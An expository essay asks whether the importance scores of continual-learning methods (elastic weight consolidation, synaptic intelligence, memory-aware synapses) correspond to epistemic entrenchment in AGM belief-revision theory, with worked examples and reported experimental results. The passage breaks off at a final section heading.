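# Parameter importance and epistemic entrenchment: whether elastic weight consolidation and its relatives rank a network's commitments

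## What is epistemic entrenchment, and why look for it in a neural network?

Epistemic entrenchment is an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly a rational agent should give them up. The term comes from the logic of belief revision, a field between philosophy and computer science that became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s. The field studies how beliefs should change when new information contradicts some of them. Roughly, when an agent has to give up some of its beliefs, it should give up the less entrenched ones first.

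An outwardly similar problem arises whenever someone trains a neural network further. The network has weights rather than a list of sentences. These are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that together determine its output for every input. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a task. When a network that has learned one task trains on another, the new training changes weights the old task relied on, and performance on the old task can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Freezing all the weights would prevent it, but the network could then learn nothing new. The conflict between keeping old learning and staying able to learn more is the stability-plasticity tradeoff.

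A language model trained further on legal documents may lose its ability to rhyme but still call torture wrong. Some of its dispositions survive later training better than others, and engineers have methods for influencing which ones do. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, scores each weight by how much past performance depends on it, and resists later changes to that weight in proportion to its score. These scores look much like degrees of entrenchment, because they indicate which weights to change last. Whether the likeness goes any deeper depends on what entrenchment is, which the logicians who introduced the concept defined precisely.

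### Belief sets and how they change

Most work on belief revision starts from the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had studied the links between belief change and conditional sentences. Isaac Levi had posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s.

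The model represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. If K contains "lying is wrong" and "Anna lied", it also contains "Anna did something wrong", "Anna did something wrong or it is raining", and infinitely many other sentences. Nobody has all of these in mind, so Levi interpreted a belief set as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she actually believes them. The theory is about these commitments, which people often fail to meet.

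Levi's reading makes a comparison with neural networks possible, because a commitment need not be written down anywhere. The difficulty is that a commitment in Levi's sense is what consistency requires the agent to accept, whether or not she does, whereas a network's dispositions are facts about what it does. A network may output that lying is wrong, that Anna lied, and that Anna did nothing wrong, but a consistent belief set cannot contain all three claims.

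The AGM model has three kinds of change. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing; the result, K + p, is everything that follows from K together with p. Contraction removes p, and the result, K ÷ p, is a part of K that no longer implies p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the whole consistent. The three fit together through an equation known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

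To accept p, the agent first withdraws whatever commits her to not-p, and then adds p. The first step, contraction, is the hard one, because deleting not-p alone achieves nothing as long as other sentences in K still imply it.

An agent could satisfy these requirements by throwing out nearly everything she believes. To rule that out, researchers appeal to a principle of minimal change. Meyer (1999), in *Semantic Belief Change*, set out several versions of it, on which an agent should minimize both losses and additions, minimize the loss of information, or keep as many beliefs as possible. Because there is often more than one way to change as little as possible, he added a principle of indifference, on which an agent should treat alike whatever she holds in equal regard.

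AGM implement this by taking all the largest subsets of K that do not imply p and selecting the best of them, by some standard of what is most worth keeping. The contracted belief set is what the selected subsets have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that contractions of this form are exactly those that satisfy six postulates. The postulate closest to minimal change is Recovery, which requires that an agent who removes p and then adds it back regains everything she believed before. It is also the most criticized. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, though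 she has no better evidence for them than the novel.

None of this determines which subsets are best, and neither does the belief set. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets are identical on these matters. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her to vote against it. Two networks can likewise give the same answers to every question today but different answers after the same further training. Abe and Bob differ in which beliefs they would give up first, and this has to be represented separately from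 the belief set.

### The entrenchment ordering

Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment in the 1980s and developed it with Makinson. In their ordering, p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, and p ≡ q means that they are equally entrenched. An entrenchment ordering must satisfy five postulates.

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r. Without this the relation would not be an ordering, and an agent could go round in circles looking for the belief to drop.
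- Dominance: if p logically implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent who gives up q must also give up p, since p would bring q straight back. She can often give up p and keep q. So p can never be the harder of the two to lose.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and". To stop believing a conjunction it is enough to stop believing one half of it, so the conjunction is no easier to lose than its weaker half.
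- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p lies outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q. Sentences the agent does not believe share the bottom place, because she has nothing to lose in giving them up.
- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth. Only logical truths occupy the top. Every other belief, however dear, is one the agent could in principle surrender.

Dominance and conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. The first three postulates also guarantee that any two sentences are comparable. By conjunctiveness, p or q is at most as entrenched as p ∧ q. If p ≤ (p ∧ q), then since p ∧ q implies q, dominance gives (p ∧ q) ≤ q, and transitivity gives p ≤ q. If instead q ≤ (p ∧ q), the same steps give q ≤ p. This is a strong result, because it means that an agent with an entrenchment ordering has at least an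 implicit view on whether she would sooner give up her belief that slavery is wrong or her belief about the boiling point of mercury.

An ordering determines a contraction by the following rule. When the agent contracts by p, and p is not a logical truth, she keeps a belief q exactly when

p < (p ∨ q)

where ∨ means "or". The disjunction makes the rule hard to take in at sight. One might expect the simpler test p < q, on which the agent keeps whatever is more entrenched than the sentence she is dropping. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation of just that kind, under the name severe withdrawal, and it has a bad consequence: of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up one always costs the agent the other, in at least one direction. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* could not give up either belief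 without disturbing the other in one of the two cases. The test with the disjunction avoids this.

A small moral case shows the rule at work. Ruth believes that Anna's remark was a lie (L), and that if it was a lie, it was wrong (L → W). She is therefore committed to its having been wrong (W). A friend whose judgment she trusts persuades her to withdraw W, without yet persuading her of the opposite. She cannot keep both L and L → W, since together they imply W. Suppose her ordering is

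W ≡ L ≡ (L ∨ W) < (W → L) < (L → W)

with logical truths above all of these. The principle about lying is what she holds most firmly. She has no ground for thinking the remark wrong apart from its being a lie, which is why "it was a lie or it was wrong" is no safer than either half. Now apply the rule to each belief in turn.

Ruth keeps L only if W < (W ∨ L), and the two are tied, so she gives L up. She keeps the principle L → W because W ∨ (L → W) is equivalent to L → W itself, which is more entrenched than W. She also keeps W → L, because W ∨ (W → L) is a logical truth. She ends up believing that the remark was wrong if and only if it was a lie, with no opinion on whether it was either. If the friend then convinces her that the remark was not wrong, she will conclude that it was not a lie, and that Anna may only have been mistaken. If she instead accepts W again, she will regain L through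 W → L, as Recovery requires.

Frank starts from the same belief set but is surer of the fact L than of the principle L → W, because he heard Anna say what she knew to be false. His ordering puts L → W and W together at the bottom, L above them, and L ∨ W above L. When he withdraws W, L passes the test and L → W fails it. He still believes that Anna lied, but he gives up the belief that if she lied, she did wrong.

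### Where the ordering is meant to come from

The postulates don't favour Ruth over Frank, but for Gärdenfors, calling q more entrenched than p means that q is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. He held that an agent who must give up a belief should choose the one with the least explanatory power and the least overall informational value. His standard example is a choice between a law of nature and a single factual statement. The law explains more, so the agent should usually keep it. Ruth handles Anna's remark in the same way, with a moral principle in place of the law.

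Under dominance, a law can never be more entrenched than any of its instances, because it implies them. "Laws before facts" can therefore only apply to facts that the law does not imply, such as the fact that Anna's remark was a lie.

Ranking beliefs by probability does not in general produce an entrenchment ordering, because the ranking can violate conjunctiveness. If two independent beliefs each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81, but the postulates require the conjunction to be exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two beliefs. Entrenchment is also independent of truth, so an agent's false beliefs can be deeply entrenched. For this reason, Rott has remarked that "epistemic", which properly concerns knowledge, is a misnomer here, and that "doxastic", which concerns belief, would be accurate.

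Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, tested whether people actually keep laws over facts. In their first experiment, 120 students at the University of Alberta read an if-then rule, a plain fact, and the conclusion that follows from the two. They then learned that the conclusion was false and chose among three ways of restoring consistency. Half of them saw the problems in meaningless symbols and half as science fiction, with rules such as "if a ruin has a force field, it has alien inhabitants." Across all versions, 22 percent of choices kept the rule and gave up the fact, which is less than the third expected from random guessing, since two of the three options rejected the rule. In the science-fiction problems where the fact was the "if" part of the rule, 58 percent rejected the rule alone, 29 percent rejected it and also became unsure of the fact, and 14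 percent kept the rule.

In a second experiment, with 43 people and five options, participants kept the rule at nearly the same rate, 23 or 26 percent depending on the form of the inference. In a third, 35 people read everyday stories. On problems like one about a photography club's admission policy, they rejected the rule in 82 percent of their choices. These students behaved like Frank. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people treat the fact as data and the rule as a hypothesis that sums up data, in which case it makes sense to blame the hypothesis.

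In two further experiments, Elio and Pelletier compared people's choices with four formal definitions of minimal change and concluded that people followed none of them. When the options included marking every disputed sentence as uncertain, many people chose to do so, even though this discarded information that a more careful revision would have kept.

The finding did not hold for all rules. Elio (1996), in *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals*, had 73 people work through similar problems in which the if-then sentence was a causal claim, a definition or a promise. She divided the causal claims by how many things can stop the cause from having its effect. For example, many things can stop a struck match from lighting, but few can keep fingerprints off a glass that someone has held with bare hands.

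| Kind of if-then sentence | Kept the sentence, rejected the fact | Rejected the sentence, kept the fact | Uncertain about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, few possible obstacles | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Causal, many possible obstacles | 37% | 41% | 23% |
| Familiar definition | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Unfamiliar definition | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Promise (fact was the "if" part) | 25% | 52% | 23% |

Robust causal rules and familiar definitions did better than the facts paired with them, contrary to the earlier pattern. Another 68 people rated their remaining belief on a seven-point scale, with similar results. They rated a causal rule 4.6 and the fact 4.0 when the rule had few obstacles, and 3.9 and 4.8 when it had many. In a last experiment, 39 people judged rules about unfamiliar cultures. The facts again mostly rated higher than the rules, by about two points when the rules were merely predictive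 and by less than one when they were causal. Elio concluded that a sentence's entrenchment depends on the kind of knowledge it conveys, not on its if-then form. She also proposed that people form the ranking while explaining the contradiction, by asking how many ways the rule could have failed, rather than consulting a ranking they already had.

These results are limited, since the participants were students taking psychology courses and the "beliefs" were sentences they had just been told to accept. Meyer, like most logicians in the field, wanted to know how agents ought to change their minds, and a survey of how undergraduates actually do so can't refute a claim about how they should. The question about promises in the table was whether someone would do what he had promised, not whether he should, so it didn't test a moral belief. Still, Elio's work makes it hard to maintain that one can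 tell how entrenched a sentence is from its outward form. The same caution applies to networks, where an importance score is computed from gradients without reference to content.

### How much of the theory is about minimal change?

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that the AGM theory follows neither of two maxims that writers on the subject, himself included, had repeated for years. The first is that an agent should change her beliefs as little as possible when she accepts something new. The second is that when she has a choice, she should give up her least entrenched beliefs. It is therefore risky to base a comparison between entrenchment and a method that penalises changes to weights on the idea that both aim to change as little as possible.

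He has a short proof against minimal change. Suppose K contains ¬p, and take two different consistent belief sets that both contain p. Some sentence s belongs to one of them, say B, but not to the other, A. Then "¬p or s" is in K and B but not in A, so A differs from K on that sentence and B does not. But "p and s" is in B and in neither K nor A, so B differs from K on that sentence and A does not. Neither set of differences includes the other. Since this holds for every pair of candidates, every consistent revision counts as minimal, however extreme. Cautiously keeping only what all the candidates share leaves the agent with nothing but p and its consequences.

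The maxim that an agent should give up the less entrenched belief fails in a more surprising way. Suppose an agent believes that Dana was late, and believes more firmly that Dana was not at fault. She is then committed to "if Dana was late, she was not at fault", and holds this conditional only as firmly as the belief that Dana was not at fault, since it rests entirely on that belief. Now she learns that Dana was at fault. The conditional and the belief that Dana was late together contradict what she has learned, so she must give one up. Under the maxim, she would give up the belief that Dana was late, because it is less entrenched. Under the AGM rule, she keeps that belief and drops the conditional, which is surely right because the conditional had no support of its own. This story illustrates a case that Rott gives in symbols. Rott shows that such a pair of beliefs exists whenever the new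 information is at least moderately surprising and the agent keeps any old belief that the new information does not itself imply. The maxim is safe only when the two beliefs together amount to exactly the sentence the agent has to abandon, and in that case it is true by definition.

One defence is that contraction, unlike revision, has a clear standard of minimal change, because one contracted set can contain another. Rott accepts this for contraction but denies that it carries over to revision. Once the agent adds the new sentence, the larger set also yields more new conclusions, so it may be no closer to her original beliefs. Another defence is that every AGM revision can be described as choosing the nearest option in some ordering. Rott replies that this description may be only a technical device, and that AGM constructions put treating tied options equally ahead of preserving beliefs,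 and even allow an agent to forget everything except the new information.

Rott argues only against the slogan. He leaves the five postulates and the contraction rule intact, and says he is taking no position on whether agents should be conservative. So for the comparison with neural networks to hold, the importance scores would have to obey something like the postulates, or the pattern of what a network keeps and loses would have to look like a contraction. It is not enough that a training method protects high-scoring weights and a rational agent protects entrenched beliefs.

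### Spheres and ranks

The same theory can be stated in terms of possible worlds instead of sentences, where a possible world is a complete and consistent description of how everything might be. This version is easier to apply to a network than the list of postulates. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all of its sentences are true, so the more an agent believes, the fewer worlds she considers possible.

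Adam Grove proposed in 1988 to surround these worlds with nested spheres. The innermost sphere holds the worlds the agent takes to be live possibilities, and each larger sphere adds worlds that are further from what she believes. To revise by p, she moves outward to the first sphere that contains any world where p is true, and takes the p-worlds in that sphere as her new set. To contract by p, she moves outward to the first sphere that contains any world where p is false, and adds the worlds in it where p is false to the set she already had. Grove proved that revision by spheres gives exactly the AGM revisions that an orderly selection produces, and hence matches revision by entrenchment. A belief's entrenchment is then the distance from the centre to the nearest world where that belief is false. Lindström and Rabinowicz later generalised Grove's approach so that several revisions can be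 equally reasonable.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had the idea for a numerical version in 1982. A ranking function κ assigns each world a number 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity, according to how far-fetched the agent finds it, with at least one world at 0. A set of worlds takes the rank of its lowest-ranked member:

κ(A) = min { κ(w) : w in A }

and the empty set has rank infinity. The agent believes p when every world in which p is false has a rank above 0. How firmly she believes it is the rank of the set of worlds where it is false, that is, the rank of the least far-fetched way for her to be wrong.

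Anna's remark needs only four worlds.

| World | Ruth's rank | Frank's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A lie, and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Not a lie, and not wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Not a lie, but wrong | 2 | 2 |
| A lie, but not wrong | 3 | 1 |

"If it was a lie, it was wrong" is false only in the last world, so Ruth believes it to degree 3 and Frank to degree 1. "It was a lie" is false in the two middle worlds, so the degree of belief is the lower of their ranks, which is 1 for Ruth and 2 for Frank. Both believe "it was wrong" to degree 1. When Ruth withdraws that belief, the nearest world where the remark was not wrong becomes possible for her, and in that world it was not a lie either. For Frank, the nearest such world is the one where it was a lie but not wrong. The contraction rule gave the same results.

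The table also explains the awkward disjunction in that rule. "W or q" is false only where W and q are both false. If it is more entrenched than W, that means the nearest worlds where W is false are closer than any world where both are false. So q is true in all of those nearest worlds, and it survives.

Ranks give distances as well as the order that spheres provide, so they can measure how much firmer Ruth's principle is than her belief about the remark. Meyer argued that an ordering of worlds is more fundamental than an ordering of sentences, because complex things are built out of simpler ones. For neural networks, there is also a practical reason to start from worlds. A network contains no sentences to order, but it has possible weight settings, which can serve as the worlds. A method such as elastic weight consolidation assigns each setting a number for how far it departs from the old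 one in ways that matter.

### The two claims

Rott mentions in passing that one can treat an entrenchment ordering like a revealed preference in economics, inferring it from what an agent gives up in a series of forced choices. One could do the same with a network by training it further in many directions and recording which of its judgments fail first. A judgment here is only a statement that is true of the network's output, such as "it calls this act wrong", and does not assume that the network believes anything. Such an ordering would summarize the results of the further training. Importance scores are supposed to offer more than that, since methods like elastic weight consolidation compute them before the later training begins.

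That leaves two claims to test. The first is that importance scores order a network's commitments in roughly the way entrenchment orders an agent's. The second is that a higher score means a firmer moral judgment. On this view, if the weights behind "cruelty is wrong" matter more to past loss than those behind "tax evasion is wrong", the network holds the judgment about cruelty more firmly. But the scores might order something other than firmness in any morally relevant sense, and they might miss some of what makes a judgment firm.

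Both claims are proposals, not established results. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed their theory for logically related sentences, and we can't rely on their proofs for anything else until someone shows that the postulates, or a reasonable substitute for them, hold there too.

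## How do the three methods decide which weights to protect?

Elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and memory-aware synapses share one mechanism. Once a network has learned an old task, the method records the value θ*_i of each weight and gives the weight an importance score. Training on the new task then minimizes

new loss + λ · Σ_i score_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The second term is the importance penalty, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the new loss. Moving a weight with a score of 10 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with a score of 0.1 by 1. The methods calculate these scores differently, so a high score means something different in each.

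### Elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) noted that a large network can do a task equally well with many different weight settings, so one that suits the new task probably lies close to the old setting. They pictured a spring tying each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more, and used probability theory to work out the stiffness.

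Let A be the data of the old task and B the data of the new one. In probabilistic terms, training looks for the weights that are most probable given the data. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior from the old task, meaning the probability of each weight setting given A alone, which now serves as the prior for the new task. The rule is exact so far. If no weight setting was favoured at the outset, −log p(θ | A) is the old loss plus a constant, so the rule amounts to minimizing the sum of the two losses. But computing the old loss at a new weight setting requires the old data, which the method assumes are gone. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore replaced the old loss with an approximation, which takes three steps.

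The first is the Laplace approximation. At θ* the old loss is at a minimum and its slope is zero, so for small changes the curvature decides how fast it rises:

old loss(θ) ≈ old loss(θ*) + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (θ_i − θ*_i)(θ_j − θ*_j)

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the old loss's second derivatives. Treating the old loss as a bowl with curvature H is the same as treating the posterior as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ* with H as its precision, the inverse of its variance. When a weight has high precision, only a narrow range of values for it fits the old data well.

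The second step puts the Fisher information in place of H. For weight i it is

F_i = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

For each old input, elastic weight consolidation takes every answer the network could give and finds how steeply the log-probability of that answer changes with a given weight. It then squares these slopes and averages them, weighting each by the network's own probability for that answer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave three reasons for using this average: it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it requires only first derivatives, and it can never be negative, so moving a weight away from its old value never lowers the penalty.

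The third step keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number per weight. A network with a million weights has a full Fisher matrix of a trillion entries, which is too many to store. What remains is the training objective of elastic weight consolidation:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

A strict derivation would also fix λ. In practice experimenters tune it.

A network with a single weight θ makes the score concrete. Suppose it gives every act of some kind a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of being wrong. The log-probability of "wrong" has slope 1 − p, and that of "not wrong" has slope −p. Weighting the squares by the network's own probabilities gives

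F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is 0.09 when p is 0.9. In this simple case F equals the curvature of the loss exactly.

### What the approximations discard

The Laplace approximation keeps only the location of one minimum of the old loss and the curvature there. A weight therefore gets a low score if small changes to it do no harm, even if a large change would ruin the old task. The approximation also leaves out equally good settings elsewhere. For example, swapping all the connections of two hidden units doesn't change the network's output, but the penalty for the swap may be very large. Kirkpatrick and colleagues themselves called the reliance on a single point a significant weakness.

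Using the Fisher information instead of the curvature takes less computation. The two agree when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers, but they can differ when the network is overconfident or poorly trained.

Keeping only the diagonal discards every interaction between weights. For example, the old task's loss might be ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which depends only on the sum of the weights, with both weights at 1 after training. Each weight then has a curvature of 1. Raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 1 leaves the loss at 0, while raising both by 1 increases it to 2. With λ at 1, the diagonal penalty is ½(1 + 1) = 1 for both changes, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

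How much this matters in a real network depends on how strongly its weights interact. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on handwritten digits. The model was small enough for them to compute the full Fisher matrix and compare it with its diagonal. The relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level they tried, about the same as if they had replaced the matrix with zeros. This result comes from only one small model of one kind, in which the gradients for different images point in nearly the same direction. The error measures how much of the matrix the diagonal omits. The entries on the diagonal are correct, and they may still be a fair guide to what happens when one weight moves alone.

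In practice, few weights get high scores. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) reports that the Fisher scores of an image-recognition network have a long tail. The paper caps the scores at 0.001, and after the third batch of training data only about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap.

### Handwritten digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. For each new task, they chose a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. Because each unit in their network connects to every pixel, every task was exactly as hard for it as the original, but each needed a different solution. Once training on a new task began, the network could no longer train on images from earlier tasks.

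The experiment compared three ways of training a network on a sequence of these tasks. Under plain training, the error on the first task rose sharply as soon as training on the second began, and it kept growing with more training and more tasks. Protecting all the weights equally greatly reduced forgetting, but left the network too little freedom to change to learn the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

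The score-weighted penalty and the equal penalty both hold the weights near their old values, so the difference in results must come from how the scores distribute the protection. The scores therefore carry information about which weights the old task needs. The experiment doesn't show how finely they rank the weights, since a crude division into "needed" and "spare" might have produced the same curves.

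Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation on longer sequences of tasks, comparing it with ordinary training plus dropout, which switches off random units during training to make a network more robust. Earlier work with dropout had achieved reasonable results on at most two scramblings. Dropout alone did not scale to more tasks, while elastic weight consolidation learned many in a row with only a modest rise in error.

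They then checked whether different tasks relied on the same weights by measuring how much the tasks' Fisher information overlapped. When they scrambled a small square of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of the image, two tasks used similar weights throughout the network. When they scrambled a 26 by 26 square, nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers. They still shared weights in the layers near the output, because the labels were the same ten digits. A high score on one of those later weights does not show which task needs it.

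In a second, much harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single agent, a deep Q-network that learns from the screen and the score, on sets of ten Atari games drawn from a pool of 19. The agent played the games in random order and returned to each several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several, but its total stayed below that of ten separate agents trained on one game each.

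The agent also had a module for recognizing which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and separate stores of recent experience. The penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of play. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the total only modestly, so poor recognition doesn't explain the shortfall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected the importance scores, because a test that added noise to the weights suggested that the method was too confident that some of them were unimportant.

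### Four ways to compute the Fisher information

Computing F_i in full is slow because it takes a separate gradient for every possible answer to every old input. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain how they computed it and released no official code, so other researchers wrote their own versions. Van de Ven (2025) compared four ways of computing F_i in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*.

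The exact version follows the formula. A second version needs less computation because it draws a single answer for each input at random from the network's own probabilities, which gives the right result on average. A third uses the label in the data instead, and statisticians call the result the empirical Fisher information. The fourth also uses the label, but it squares the combined gradient of a whole batch of examples, while the other three square each example's gradient separately. Van de Ven traced this shortcut to PyTorch, a programming library that makes combined gradients much easier to get than individual ones. Two popular toolkits for continual learning use the shortcut, so it is probably the most common version.

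These can differ widely in the network with one weight. Let p be 0.9 and suppose there are ten old examples, either all labelled "wrong" or nine labelled "wrong" and one "not wrong". In the first case, each example has a gradient of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, a ninth of the exact score. In the second case, p = 0.9 minimizes the loss, so the nine gradients of 0.1 and the one of −0.9 cancel, and a batch of all ten gives a score of zero. The table lists these figures with the accuracies that van de Ven measured on a sequence of five tasks made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

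| Version | One-weight score, all ten labelled "wrong" | One-weight score, nine of ten labelled "wrong" | Accuracy after five CIFAR-10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.09 | 0.09 | 84.9% |
| Sampled labels | 0.09 on average | 0.09 on average | 83.8% |
| Data labels | 0.01 | 0.09 | 83.3% |
| Batched gradients | 0.01 | 0 | 83.4% |
| No protection | – | – | 69.5% |

The accuracies are averages over 30 runs at the best λ for each version, with standard errors of about 0.7 points for the protected versions. The exact computation beats the other protected versions by only 1.1 to 1.6 points, while every protected version beats no protection by at least 14. Van de Ven found that computing the exact score on only 500 examples gave 84.6 percent with less computation, and recommended this way of saving time. On an easier sequence of tasks made from MNIST, all four versions reached about 99 percent,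 against 85 percent with no protection. However, the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between the exact and the batched versions.

So the size of an importance score means little unless you know which code produced it. Tuning λ can compensate when one version's scores are all larger by the same factor, but it can't correct for differences in how the versions rank the weights. Van de Ven compared the versions' accuracy, which is a separate matter from whether they rank the weights alike.

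### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wanted a score that could be computed locally at each weight during training. They called the weights synapses, after the connections between brain cells. Elastic weight consolidation computes its scores from the final weights, in a separate phase after training. Synaptic intelligence instead scores each weight by how much it contributed to reducing the loss.

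In a small training step, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient times the distance the weight moves. Each term in the sum belongs to one weight. Adding up a weight's terms over all the steps, with the sign reversed so that a fall in the loss counts as positive, gives its contribution:

ω_i = −Σ_t (∂L/∂θ_i at step t) · (change in θ_i at step t)

With exact gradients and very small steps, the contributions of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss. The importance score divides the contribution by the square of the net distance Δ_i that the weight travelled:

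Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that keeps the score finite for a weight that ends up where it started. The division makes sense because the score has to work inside a penalty that multiplies it by a squared distance. Zenke and colleagues chose it so that the penalty forms a bowl with its lowest point at the final weights and the same drop over the same distance as the real training run.

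A loss with one weight, (h/2)(θ − μ)², provides a check. Its curvature is h and its minimum is at μ. Gradient descent from a starting point θ₀ reduces the loss by (h/2)(θ₀ − μ)² while the weight travels a distance of θ₀ − μ. Dividing by the squared distance, and ignoring ξ, leaves

Ω = h/2

With h = 4, μ = 3 and a start at 0, the loss falls from 18 to 0, the squared distance is 9, and the score is 2. A start at 1 gives 8 divided by 4, again 2. The starting point drops out, and the score is half the curvature. The half is not a disagreement with elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty already has a factor of ½ in front. Both penalties come to 2(θ − 3)² when their strength settings are 1, which reproduces the old loss exactly. (The formula that Zenke and colleagues print for this case lacks the factor of ½, although it follows from their general result.)

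The agreement depends on the curvature being the same everywhere. If training moves a weight down a steep part of the loss and into a flat region, synaptic intelligence gives the weight a high score because its movement greatly reduced the loss. But its Fisher information is close to zero because small changes to it no longer make any difference. Zenke and colleagues said that no simple correspondence holds for these more general losses. When weights interact, the synaptic intelligence score also depends on where training started, though for a quadratic loss, averaging over random starting points recovers the curvature.

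*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), which still uses the method, notes that the gradient in the contribution formula comes only from the loss on the data, while other things can affect the weight's movement. These include extra terms in the training objective and the capping of large gradients. From the second task on, the importance penalty is one of those extra terms, so a weight may gain or lose credit for a movement that the penalty caused.

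On the scrambled digits, synaptic intelligence kept accuracy high over ten tasks, comparable to elastic weight consolidation. Zenke and colleagues also found that without a penalty, the weights in the second hidden layer that contributed most to one task tended to contribute most to the others. With the penalty, the contributions were largely uncorrelated, which suggests that the penalty pushed later tasks onto weights that earlier tasks had not relied on.

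### Memory-aware synapses

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, left the loss out of the score altogether and measured how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. A network usually outputs a list of numbers, so they summed the squares of these to get the squared norm of the output, and took

Ω_i = average over inputs x of | ∂‖output(x)‖² / ∂θ_i |

Reducing the output to a single number, its norm, requires only one gradient computation per input. This could in principle miss changes that alter the answer but not the norm. However, Aljundi and colleagues compared this approach with using gradients of the full output and found no real difference, with forgetting of 0.50 percent against 0.51 percent.

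The formula uses no labels, so the method protects whatever the network outputs, correct or not. If a network classifies every white lie as a grave wrong, the method scores the weights behind that output in the same way as those behind its better judgments. But it can compute the scores without training data, at any time and from any inputs, including those the network receives in use.

Aljundi and colleagues used this freedom when they trained a network on eight image-recognition tasks in a row, starting with a set of flower species. When they computed the scores only on images of one species, the Krishna Kamal flower, the network lost 2 percent of its accuracy on that species over the sequence, compared with 8 percent on the flower set as a whole. It also reached 84 percent on the last task, against 69 percent with the ordinary scores, because more of its weights were free to change. A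 weight's importance score therefore depends on the inputs used to compute it. Elastic weight consolidation also averages over old inputs, so a different mix of old cases would change its ranking too.

On sequences of two tasks, the three methods did about equally well. After learning flowers and then birds, the network had lost 0.7 points of accuracy on flowers with memory-aware synapses, 1.6 with elastic weight consolidation and 2.9 with synaptic intelligence, compared with 13.2 under plain training. When indoor scenes were followed by birds, elastic weight consolidation lost the least, 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 and 1.5 for the other two. All these networks had already been trained on a large image collection, which Aljundi and colleagues argued puts synaptic intelligence at a disadvantage, because a weight that already has a good value may hardly change during the task, so the method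 underrates its importance.

| | What the score measures | Data it needs | When one computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Sensitivity of the output probabilities at the final weights | Old inputs; also their labels in the common shortcuts | After training on the task |
| Synaptic intelligence | Share of the fall in loss, per squared distance travelled | The labelled training data, as training uses them | During training |
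| Memory-aware synapses | Sensitivity of the size of the output at the final weights | Any inputs, without labels | After training, or later in use |

Versions of elastic weight consolidation that use the labels in the data cannot use unlabelled data. Aljundi and colleagues listed this as a limit of the method in general, but the exact Fisher information weights the possible labels by the network's own probabilities. It too therefore depends on what the network outputs, whether or not the output is right.

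### How far the three scores agree

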